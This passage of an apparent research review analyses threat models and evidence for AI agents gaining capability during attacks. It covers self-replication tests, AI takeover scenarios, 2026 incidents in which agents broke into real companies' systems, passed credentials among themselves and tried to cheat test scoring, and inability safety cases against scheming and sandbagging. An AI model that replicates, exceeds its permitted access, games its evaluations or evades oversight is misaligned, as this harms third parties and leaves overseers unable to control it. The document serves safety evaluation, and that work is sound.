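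All 30 real cases ended in sabotage, so they cannot show how many employees acquire hidden access and never misuse it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply more widely, and that their proposed countermeasures rest on expert opinion because the case files rarely showed what would have worked. They also say that system dynamics can suggest, for example, whether a bank that checks the backgrounds of new employees will lose less to fraud than it otherwise would, but cannot predict when an attack will happen.

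*Modeling the Emergence of Insider Threat Vulnerabilities* (Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues, 2006) turned similar loops into a computer simulation of long-term fraud. The simulated insider first tests the organisation's defences. Each undetected test raises the insider's estimate of the chance of success, and once that estimate passes a certain level, the insider starts to attack. Meanwhile, the defenders see nothing wrong and relax, but they become stricter again when the attacks begin.

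The security technology and the insider's skill stay the same throughout the simulation. The organisation becomes vulnerable because the beliefs of people on both sides change. However, Martinez-Moyano and colleagues chose the simulation's settings to reproduce the pattern in real cases, so the match is not independent evidence that the loops exist.

### Causes that run in circles

The trust trap is hard to describe as a chain of events because each part is both a cause and an effect of the others. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has made this argument about accidents in general. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argues that explanations of accidents need to go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational factors.

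Suppose a factory explodes. An investigator might trace the explosion back to a spark, a gas leak and a worn valve. But the valve may have worn out because managers cut back on inspections after ten years without an accident, even though the inspections had produced that safety record. A chain of events could include the cutback, but it would not show that the same thing is likely to happen again after the factory replaces the valve and resumes inspections. The investigator also has to decide where the chain begins, and Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* discusses how subjective such choices are.

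*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) lists fault trees among the tools whose assumptions about causes are no longer complete. Attack trees inherited their structure from fault trees, so the criticism applies to them too. It matters more for an AI system that works inside a company for months than for an attack that lasts an afternoon, since managers are unlikely to become complacent in so short a time.

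Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, such as a manager, gives instructions to a process, receives information about the results and adjusts the instructions. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding ways in which this control could fail. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI systems. The method has four steps:

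1. Identify the harms to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what information they receive.
3. List the unsafe control actions. An operator might fail to shut down an AI system, shut it down unnecessarily, act too late, or end a restriction too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each one.

Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple structure in which a person controls a process that contains an AI system. Control could fail if the operator underestimates the system, either because it has developed new abilities or because it deliberately performed badly on tests. The operator would then rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. Control could also fail if the organisation depends on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to turn it off.

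The qualitative analysis lists ways to lose control but assigns them no probabilities. It models the control structure rather than the attacker's skill. An analyst can record that the AI system has become more capable than the operator realises, but the method has no rule for how one success would make the next more likely. Barrett and colleagues leave self-improving systems and groups of AI agents for future work.

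Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues point out that controls often get worse over time as people become complacent or rely on an outdated understanding of the system. STPA draws attention to this problem, which a model of the attacker alone would miss. The chance of success at a step, pᵢ(c), depends on the defences as well as on the attacker's capability c, so it can rise during an attack even if c stays the same.

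### Loops and lists in models of AI attackers

Several threat models describe an AI system that gains resources or skill as it goes along. In some, completing one stage makes the system better at later ones, while others only list the stages in order.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI takeover in four phases. At first, an AI system depends on its human developers for improvements. It then becomes better than they are at designing AI and starts to improve itself. Next, it prepares in secret, hiding its aims and perhaps escaping onto the internet. Finally, it acts openly, once it is too strong for anyone to stop. Completed phases raise the system's capability in this scenario, because self-improvement provides the skills it needs for the last two. But Bostrom does not estimate how much each improvement would help with the next, so the scenario shows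 what a strong feedback loop could lead to without showing how likely one is.

By 2023, researchers were testing some of the abilities an AI system would need to expand without human help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation". It consists of making money, using it to obtain computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and changing strategy when something fails. An AI system can meet this definition without being able to steal its own weights, since someone else might steal or leak them.

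These abilities form a loop, and a system that completes it becomes more capable. Kinniment and colleagues explain that the system's copies could pay for more copies, make themselves faster, write better software for themselves, and possibly train more advanced successors. They conclude that once a system can do this, it is much harder to put an upper limit on its capabilities. The system could become far more capable than it was at the start.

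"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested agents built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time on 12 separate tasks, and the agents could complete only the easiest. In one task, the agent had to set up a language model on a rented server, but the testers provided the account that paid for it. An agent that did well on one task had no more money or computing power for the next, so the tests could not show whether completing some steps would make the others easier.

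Google DeepMind used the term "self-proliferation" for a similar idea, in which an AI system earns money, acquires computing power, copies itself and improves. The loop continues only if each copy can do what the original did. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) counts a copy only if it runs separately from the original and has the same functions, so that it could go on to copy itself. By that definition, 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves to a device they had access to.

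Other models leave the feedback out. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps pathways for six risks. One is sudden loss of control, in which an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent, perhaps by improving itself. The pathway begins with a system that is already superintelligent, so any feedback is over before the first stage. The system then creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the pathway ends with human extinction. Chin classifies this risk as linear, and recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and methods such as STPA for non-linear ones.

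Chin classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear. In that pathway, AI systems take over more and more work until people can no longer earn enough to live on. The growth is mainly in society's dependence on AI, which could increase even if the AI systems became no more capable. Neither pathway includes probabilities.

A 2026 threat matrix for rogue AI agents uses the ATT&CK format and has six tactics: discovery, defence evasion, resource acquisition, exfiltration, replication and persistence. The tactics can overlap, but the matrix rates an agent's ability at each technique separately, and success at one does not change the rating of another. The matrix classifies research that improves the agent's own abilities as persistence, although an agent that improved itself would probably get better at all six tactics.

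The two profiles that Bollinger and colleagues developed in 2026 differ in the same way. Their power-seeking agent reports software flaws to companies that pay for them, and spends the money on computing power. Bollinger and colleagues assume that more computing power makes the agent more capable, so completed steps raise its capability, but they do not estimate by how much. They add that such an agent might not need to copy its weights if it could keep buying access to a model from commercial providers. A provider could then weaken the loop by closing the agent's accounts.

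Their other profile, institutional compromise, describes an AI system that an organisation has deliberately given wide access. In their hypothetical scenario, a defence ministry uses one to manage military supplies. The system pursues efficiency too aggressively and makes decisions the commanders did not intend. Over six months, the supply chain comes to depend on those decisions, and overriding them becomes disruptive. The system needs no new skill or access for this. As in the trust trap, the people around it become less able to respond.

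### When copying outpaces losses

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how much feedback can affect the result. An AI agent tries to spread by copying itself to new machines. The copies take turns. On its turn, a copy either becomes two, with probability p, or disappears, for instance because a cloud provider closes its account. Each copy leaves an average of 2p copies behind, so the growth threshold is p = 0.5.

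Let x be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. Either the copy disappears on its first turn, or it becomes two copies and the descendants of both die out:

x = (1 − p) + p × x²

The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = (1 − p)/p, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. If p is 0.45, the second solution is greater than 1, so extinction is certain. If p is 0.6, the probability is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. An attacker with this p is above the growth threshold, but it will still usually fail if it starts with one copy, because a little bad luck at the beginning is enough to end the attack.

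In a fixed-attacker model with p at 0.45, the agent therefore has no chance of surviving indefinitely. But suppose that five copies together have enough computing power to find a better way of copying, which permanently raises p to 0.6. The agent's chance of survival then depends on how likely it is to reach five copies before it dies out.

Let hₙ be the chance of reaching five copies when there are n. With no copies the chance is 0, and with five it is 1. In between, the next turn adds a copy with probability 0.45 and removes one with probability 0.55, so

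hₙ = 0.45 × hₙ₊₁ + 0.55 × hₙ₋₁

Rearranging this shows that each step up, from hₙ to hₙ₊₁, is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as large as the step before. The five steps from h₀ to h₅ are therefore in the proportions 1, 1.22, 1.49, 1.83 and 2.23, which add up to 7.77. Since the chance rises from 0 at h₀ to 1 at h₅, the first step is 1/7.77, so a single copy has about a 13 per cent chance of reaching five.

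Once there are five copies and p is 0.6, the attack ends only if the descendants of all five die out. The chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of survival from that point is about 87 per cent. Multiplying this by the 0.129 chance of reaching five copies gives the agent's overall chance of surviving indefinitely, which is 0.129 × 0.868, or about 11 per cent.

An evaluator who tested a single copy could measure p perfectly, at 0.45, and still wrongly conclude that the agent was certain to die out, when the actual probability is 89 per cent. With p fixed, the agent eventually dies out even after a run of good luck, but in the other model the run can last long enough for the agent to make a permanent improvement.

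### Losses, limits and diminishing returns

A critic could object that this model assumes its conclusion. Nothing in the example justifies the increase from 0.45 to 0.6, and without it the chance of survival is zero. The objection also applies to Bostrom's scenario and to the power-seeking agent, since neither comes with an estimate of how strong the feedback is. But a fixed-attacker model makes an assumption too, which is that five copies are no better at copying themselves than one. And including feedback does not guarantee that the attacker will grow, as these variations on the example show:

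| Variation | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|
| Original example | 11% |
| The attacker starts with three copies | 42% |
| The improvement lasts only while there are at least five copies | 8% |
| The improvement raises p to 0.52 instead of 0.6 | 4% |
| The improvement requires ten copies instead of five | 3% |
| The improvement raises p to 0.49 instead of 0.6 | 0% |

Diminishing returns can keep an attacker below the growth threshold however many improvements it makes. Suppose the first improvement raises p from 0.45 to 0.47, the second to 0.48, the third to 0.485, and so on, with each gain half as large as the last. Then p keeps rising but never reaches 0.49, so extinction is still certain.

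Growth also stops if the attacker runs out of something it needs. In a diagram of stocks and flows, a cloud marks where a flow enters or leaves the model. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* notes that clouds are assumed to have infinite capacity, and that analysts should question this assumption. In the earlier example of hijacked computers, the supply of new victims was unlimited. Suppose only 1,000 computers are vulnerable. Once the criminal controls 200, a fifth of the attempts achieve nothing because they target computers already hijacked. The weekly gain then falls from 10 to 8 per cent, which equals the losses, and the number stays at about 200.

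A limit on the number of copies protects the defender more when it is low. If p is 0.6 and the number of copies is limited, they are bound to die out eventually, because a long enough run of bad luck will come. Starting at the limit, this takes an average of about 800 turns if the limit is ten copies and about 50,000 if it is 20. If each copy takes one turn a week, those averages are about two years and more than 50 years.

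The example also treats each loss as independent, which probably overstates the attacker's resilience. A defender who learns to recognise one copy may find all the others that share its weights. If there is a 1 per cent chance each week that someone shuts down every copy at once, even a very large population has a 59 per cent chance of lasting a year and about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting ten.

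To replace the hypothetical numbers with real ones, an evaluator would have to measure:

- how often a copy manages to produce another working copy before defenders remove it
- how much this success rate rises as the agent gains copies, money or computing power
- whether the improvement remains after the agent loses what it gained
- how often a single action by defenders removes many copies at once
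- how many machines the agent could realistically obtain

Near the growth threshold, these measurements must be very precise. If p is about 0.5, a hundred trials give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, too wide to show whether the agent is above or below the threshold. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 2,500 trials. The rate of loss may be even harder to measure, because it depends on how quickly cloud providers, banks and network owners react, and a test network contains none of them.

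## What experiments and incidents show about AI agents gaining capability

Researchers have measured parts of this feedback loop separately. Some have tested whether more computing power makes an agent better at hacking, and others whether an agent can break into a machine and run a copy of itself there. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which gave some evidence from outside the laboratory. The cases differ in what grew (skill, knowledge, access, resources or the number of copies), who caused the growth, and whether later steps became easier.

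### Improving an agent for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much a human attacker could improve a hacking agent just by spending computing power on it. They built the agent on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download, and tested it on puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. They used three sets of puzzles: InterCode CTF, from a competition for high-school students; NYU CTF, from one run by New York University; and Cybench, which SaferAI also used. They tried five methods:

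| Method | What the attacker does | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the agent from the beginning up to ten times | Resources |
| Longer attempts | Allows up to 30 rounds of action instead of 10 | Resources |
| Rewritten prompts | Has the model read its last failure and add advice to its own instructions | Knowledge of one puzzle |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful solutions to practice puzzles | Skill |
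| Redesigned workflow | Has the model propose new ways to organise its work, and keeps those that do best on practice puzzles | Skill |

Repeated and longer attempts helped on all three sets, although each addition helped less than the one before. Wei and colleagues tested the other methods only on InterCode CTF, where the original agent solved an average of 58 per cent of the test puzzles in a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, the best method raised that rate by more than 40 per cent, to above 81 per cent. The computing cost less than $36.

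Part of this gain comes from trying again. The 58 per cent is for one attempt, while for the higher figure, a puzzle counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If the agent had a 58 per cent chance at every puzzle, a second independent attempt would raise the total to 1 − 0.42², or 82 per cent. In practice, repetition helps less because some puzzles are easy for the agent and others are beyond it. Rewriting the prompt worked better than plain repetition, so the agent did learn from its failures, but advice about one puzzle does not help with the next.

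Self-training can teach a model skills that it can use on new problems. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful solutions to the practice puzzles and trained the model on them for five passes. It then did better than the original on new puzzles, however many attempts it had. Ten passes made its first attempt at the practice puzzles more likely to succeed, but its solutions became less varied, so further attempts added less.

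### Targets that cannot be reset

An attacker can try repeatedly only if a failure leaves the target unchanged. Someone who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can keep guessing at them on their own computer, but not on a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets a single attempt at a target that cannot be reset, which rules out repeated attempts and rewriting prompts after each failure. The attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which usually takes more computing power. Attackers with little computing power are therefore mainly a risk to targets that can be reset.

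The distinction between targets that allow one attempt and targets that allow many is not always strict. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can gather information about a target, build a duplicate and practise on it. Reconnaissance then raises the attacker's capability, because it lets the attacker rehearse many times for a target that allows only one attempt. How much this helps depends on how closely the duplicate matches the original, including its defences.

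The study bears only indirectly on an AI system that improves itself during an attack. A person decided how to use the computing power, started the training and chose which version of the agent to use. The agent did not have to obtain the chip or risk detection while it trained. The model that proposed new workflows also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not show whether a better agent would find the next improvement sooner.

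### Testing self-replication in parts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a modified fault tree to divide self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, running them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those machines without coming back under human control. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests these abilities separately with 20 types of task.

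The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The ten-attempt standard is generous, since an agent with only a 7 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All seven failed to forge the photographs needed to pass an identity check, although AISI expected better image generators to change that.

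As in the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent that succeeds at one task gains nothing it can use in the next. AISI therefore concludes that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but that even a model that can do them all might fail to combine them.

Even the first half of that inference depends on the route AISI had in mind. An agent that takes over someone else's machine does not need to pay for one or prove its identity, and one that runs on a freely available model can download the weights instead of stealing them.

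### Breaking in and copying

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested this other route. They told each agent to break into a second machine, copy a model onto it with the software and instructions it needed, and start the copy running. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The success rates below leave out runs in which the agent refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did in more than half of its runs:

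| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The rapid increase between versions came from outside, because Anthropic and OpenAI trained the better models. None of these six models copied itself. Their weights stay on their developers' servers, so the agents installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. When Air and colleagues tested that model as the attacker, it succeeded in only 19 per cent of runs, so a chain of attacks that began with Opus 4.6 would continue with a much less capable agent.

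The Qwen models copied themselves in some runs. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of runs, as often as GPT-5.4. The larger, older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs, but most of those runs failed later, often because the second agent it had started to do the copying could not find the model's files.

Air and colleagues deliberately made the targets weak, giving each a single flaw of a common type and no further defences. The targets also had the hardware to run a large language model, which most computers a hacker might reach lack. The results show that the whole sequence is possible, but success rates would probably be much lower against well-defended machines.

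Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could continue the attack. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third. Each target had a different kind of flaw, so the success rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder, not because the copies were worse than the original. Attacking the same target at every stage would separate the two explanations.

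In another demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

The agent gained three machines and three copies of itself, but no skill, because every copy had the same weights. The copies did not pool their computing power or share what they had learned. The set-up directed each copy only to the next machine in line, so the total grew from one to four. It would have reached eight if every copy had made another at each stage. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the experiment did not measure a rate of loss, which is needed to show whether the agent was above the growth threshold.

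The researchers told the agents to replicate, so the experiment measured their ability to replicate rather than their inclination to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when put under operational pressure, though those models already had access to the machines they needed.

### Starting a deployment and keeping it running

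Making a copy on an undefended machine is easier than keeping it running in a company whose staff are looking for it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the models and safeguards of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents used inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust.

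According to 80,000 Hours' video *Landmark new METR report*, an agent could start an unauthorised deployment with roughly the computing power available to the employee it works for. To keep the deployment running, the agent would have to maintain working credentials, set up backup copies and leave records that would withstand an investigation, all without a serious mistake. It could therefore gain the computing power and still lose everything within days. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its judgement may not hold for later models.

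Earning money was another weakness. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made $0 across four runs. An agent that cannot earn money can still steal computing power, but it cannot use earnings to keep paying for copies of itself.

### What new access made possible

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to attack a fictional company. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

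The incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows most clearly how one gain led to another. The model reached the internet after about 30 actions, using credentials it had found in the test. It then set out to publish a malicious software package in a public repository so that the fictional company would install it. It needed an email address to register an account, and it tried to get money for a phone number so that it could set up the email address. When that failed, it found a free email service instead. It published the package after about 1,400 actions.

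Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new software for threats. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter that company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour. The model then began work on another package, but the session ended before it finished.

Each gain in access let the model do something new. Internet access was the most useful, because it let the model reach email services, the repository and the security company. The leaked credentials worked at only one company, and nothing Anthropic reports suggests that they helped the model anywhere else. The model failed to get money, but the attack continued because money was only one way to get an email address. In an attack tree, getting an email address would be an OR node with a cheaper branch that the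 model discovered partway through.

The other incidents also show gains in access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. A threat model based on the attacker's capability would not predict whether the AI stopped or continued, because its access was the same in both cases.

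The incidents show no sign that any of the models became more skilled. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that none copied itself to another machine. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of the four incidents.

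### Agents that shared what they had gained

Agents did coordinate in a larger incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently hoping to learn how to cheat on the test.

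OpenAI describes how one agent's discoveries helped others. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials online and posted them where other agents could use them. The next day, an agent found how to make a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data, and agents in separate tests repeated the method. Once they could run commands on one machine, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

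This comes closer to a reinforcing loop than anything in the Anthropic incidents. Agents used their access to get credentials, which gave them more access, and news of each success drew in more agents. After one agent posted a working method, hundreds switched from other projects to the attack. The group became more capable without any agent having to become more skilled, because each could start from what the others had found.

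METR judged that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. In some experiments, an agent risked failing its own test to obtain information for the others, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. But during the period METR investigated, the group never achieved its main aim of finding a general way to trick the test's scoring system. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. There was no comparison group of isolated agents with the same total computing time, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

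OpenAI started all the agents, so their number did not grow through copying. Participation rose when new batches began on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July many runs ended, including those of the agents that had been coordinating the attack, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. The agents could pass on credentials and methods, but they did not replace the agents whose runs had ended.

Some gains outlasted the agents that made them. OpenAI shut down a compromised software store and revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while an earlier message system was in use. Such training could turn one agent's discovery into a lasting skill of the model, but OpenAI does not measure whether it did. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys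 and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar, smaller-scale incident during 122 runs of a hacking test in July 2026 that deliberately gave agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the test did not call for against real people or organisations. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. The most serious attempt, to insert malicious code into a public software project, failed because the project's maintainer refused to accept it, and what the agents had gained did not help them get past that check.

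These leftovers make it harder to measure an agent's starting capability. Restoring the test network before every run does not remove a note or an account that an earlier agent left on the internet. A later agent may therefore start with more capability than the evaluator intended. If it does, its result partly reflects what earlier agents gained, and the runs are not independent.

### Which parts of the loop have evidence

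A complete growth loop would need several links. The experiments and incidents provide evidence for some of them:

| Link | Has it happened? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one system opens another | Yes, without human direction | Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| One agent's gains help other agents | Yes, without human direction, but people had started all the agents | Incidents at OpenAI and AISI |
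| A captured machine runs a working copy | Only when researchers told the agent to do it | Air and colleagues |
| The copy makes another copy | Only when researchers told the agent to do it | Air and colleagues |
| Extra computing power makes the agent more capable | Only when people directed the spending | Wei and colleagues |
| The agent obtains money and buys computing power | Not outside simulations | Anthropic and 80,000 Hours describe failed attempts to get money |
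| Each improvement makes the next one faster | No | None of the studies tested it |
| Copies survive sustained efforts to remove them | No | Air and colleagues had no defenders in their tests |

The most important gap in this evidence is that researchers have tested two steps only separately. Air and colleagues showed that an agent can capture a machine with a powerful chip, and Wei and colleagues showed that a person can use such a chip to improve an agent. The last machine in the chain from Canada to India had an H100, and eight hours on it would equal the whole computing budget that Wei and colleagues used. But the copy of the agent on that machine already needed the chip to run. To improve itself, it would also have had to choose training over further attacks, train without help, and avoid detection for several more hours. Wei and colleagues used an older model and fairly easy puzzles,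 so a newer agent might gain less from the same budget.

### How strong the evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would apply outside the laboratory.

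They called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. They rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", because the two studies they reviewed pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of harm.

The most common weakness was that results might not apply outside artificial tests, and none of the 19 studies scored high on this measure. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities more realistically in a responsible way, since a fully realistic test of self-replication would mean releasing an agent that might replicate. The 2026 incidents partly avoid this problem because they involved real companies and defenders. But they were accidents with no control group, and much of what is known about them comes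 from the organisations responsible. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident was independent, but it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

Uuk and colleagues assess each property separately and do not model how the properties might combine, so their review cannot show whether success at one step would make another easier. It also covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025, before most of the rise in success rates that Air and colleagues measured.

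## What an evaluator may conclude from each kind of model

Evaluators usually have to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to use before anyone has measured how much it could gain during an attack. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and railways. The simplest safety case for an AI system is the inability argument introduced earlier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as an argument that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. An evaluator who can show this does not need to know what the system will try to do, which is harder to test.

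### The premises of an inability argument

Let X be a step that the harm requires, such as breaking into a particular server. The argument works only if all three of these premises are true:

| Premise | Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Required step | Every path to the harm includes X | There is a path without X that nobody thought of |
| Failed test | The system fails at X under thorough testing | The testers missed a better way to use the system, or it failed on purpose |
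| Unchanged ability | The system is no better at X during an attack than it was in the test | It gains something useful on the way to X |

Suppose an insurer gives a burglar an afternoon to open a safe, and he fails. If he could carry the whole safe away, the required-step premise is false. If he was only pretending to struggle, the failed-test premise is false. But if he later buys a drill, both premises can still be true, because he still has to open the safe and really could not open it during the test. Only the unchanged-ability premise, which a fixed-attacker model assumes, is false.

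Either kind of model can also have an incomplete list of paths. In the Anthropic incident described earlier, an evaluator might have ruled out the attack because the agent could not get money, but the agent found a way to do without it.

Some inability arguments depend on the required-step premise more than others. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments, which test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which show that the system lacks a skill the action is assumed to require. For manipulation, these skills include strategic planning and understanding what other people think. A direct argument does not have to prove that the skill is necessary, but it can take many tests. The paper gives the example of requiring 99 per cent confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Even if the system never succeeded, meeting that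 standard would take about 4,600 independent trials, and realistic manipulation tests need human participants.

A system with a low success rate can still succeed if it makes enough attempts. If it succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. Both direct and indirect arguments also depend on the assumption that the system's ability will stay the same after the test.

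### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what a full inability argument for cyberattacks might look like. The authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and from AISI, which was then called the AI Safety Institute. Their template has three main steps:

1. The developer lists risk models, each with a threat actor, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
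2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are easier to test than a real attack. The example uses two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
3. The developer tests whether the AI system raises the non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If it falls short on either set of puzzles, the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern.

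Each step depends on a further claim. The list of risk models must be adequate, the puzzles must predict success in real attacks, and the tests must bring out the system's full ability. The template also includes "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not follow from its evidence. One is that scores on separate sets of tasks may miss interaction effects. This is the closest the template comes to addressing the problem of a changing attacker, since success at finding a flaw could help the attacker exploit it.

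Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot help with these, they consider it unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is reasonable when difficulty stays the same throughout an attack. But an attack with a very hard final step may look difficult only because the analyst assumed that the attacker reaches that step unprepared.

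The template allows for some gains in capability. Testers may need to give the system tools such as a web browser, try many prompts, and train it further on examples of the task. They should continue until more effort brings little improvement. The developer also monitors for new kinds of attack after release, revises the safety case if necessary, and has a plan for taking the system offline quickly. These measures address improvements that users make before an attack and changes in the outside world.

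The template leaves out capability gains made by the AI system itself because its attacker is a human. Goemans and colleagues left AI systems that act on their own to later research, calling such capabilities speculative in 2024. They also did not settle how a developer could know that the list of risk models was complete.

### What followed the template

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about an AI system acting on its own. It covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company and concerned "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming system would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The company's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

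Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They challenged the required-step premise by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because the software already had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed.

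The CrowdStrike case is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases show that one bad change can cause this much damage, which makes it harder to claim that severe harm always requires exceptional stealth. But both were accidents, so they do not show that someone could cause such damage on purpose and escape suspicion beforehand.

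The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about deployment. Google DeepMind had not made clear whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and context built up during earlier work. If it did not include them, the tests could not establish the premise that the model's ability was unchanged.

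Conclusions about situational awareness also depend on how researchers score the evidence. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible" that AI systems had situational awareness. Stricter scoring of the same studies changed the rating to "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". An inability argument that depends on this property could therefore pass or fail because of the scoring method.

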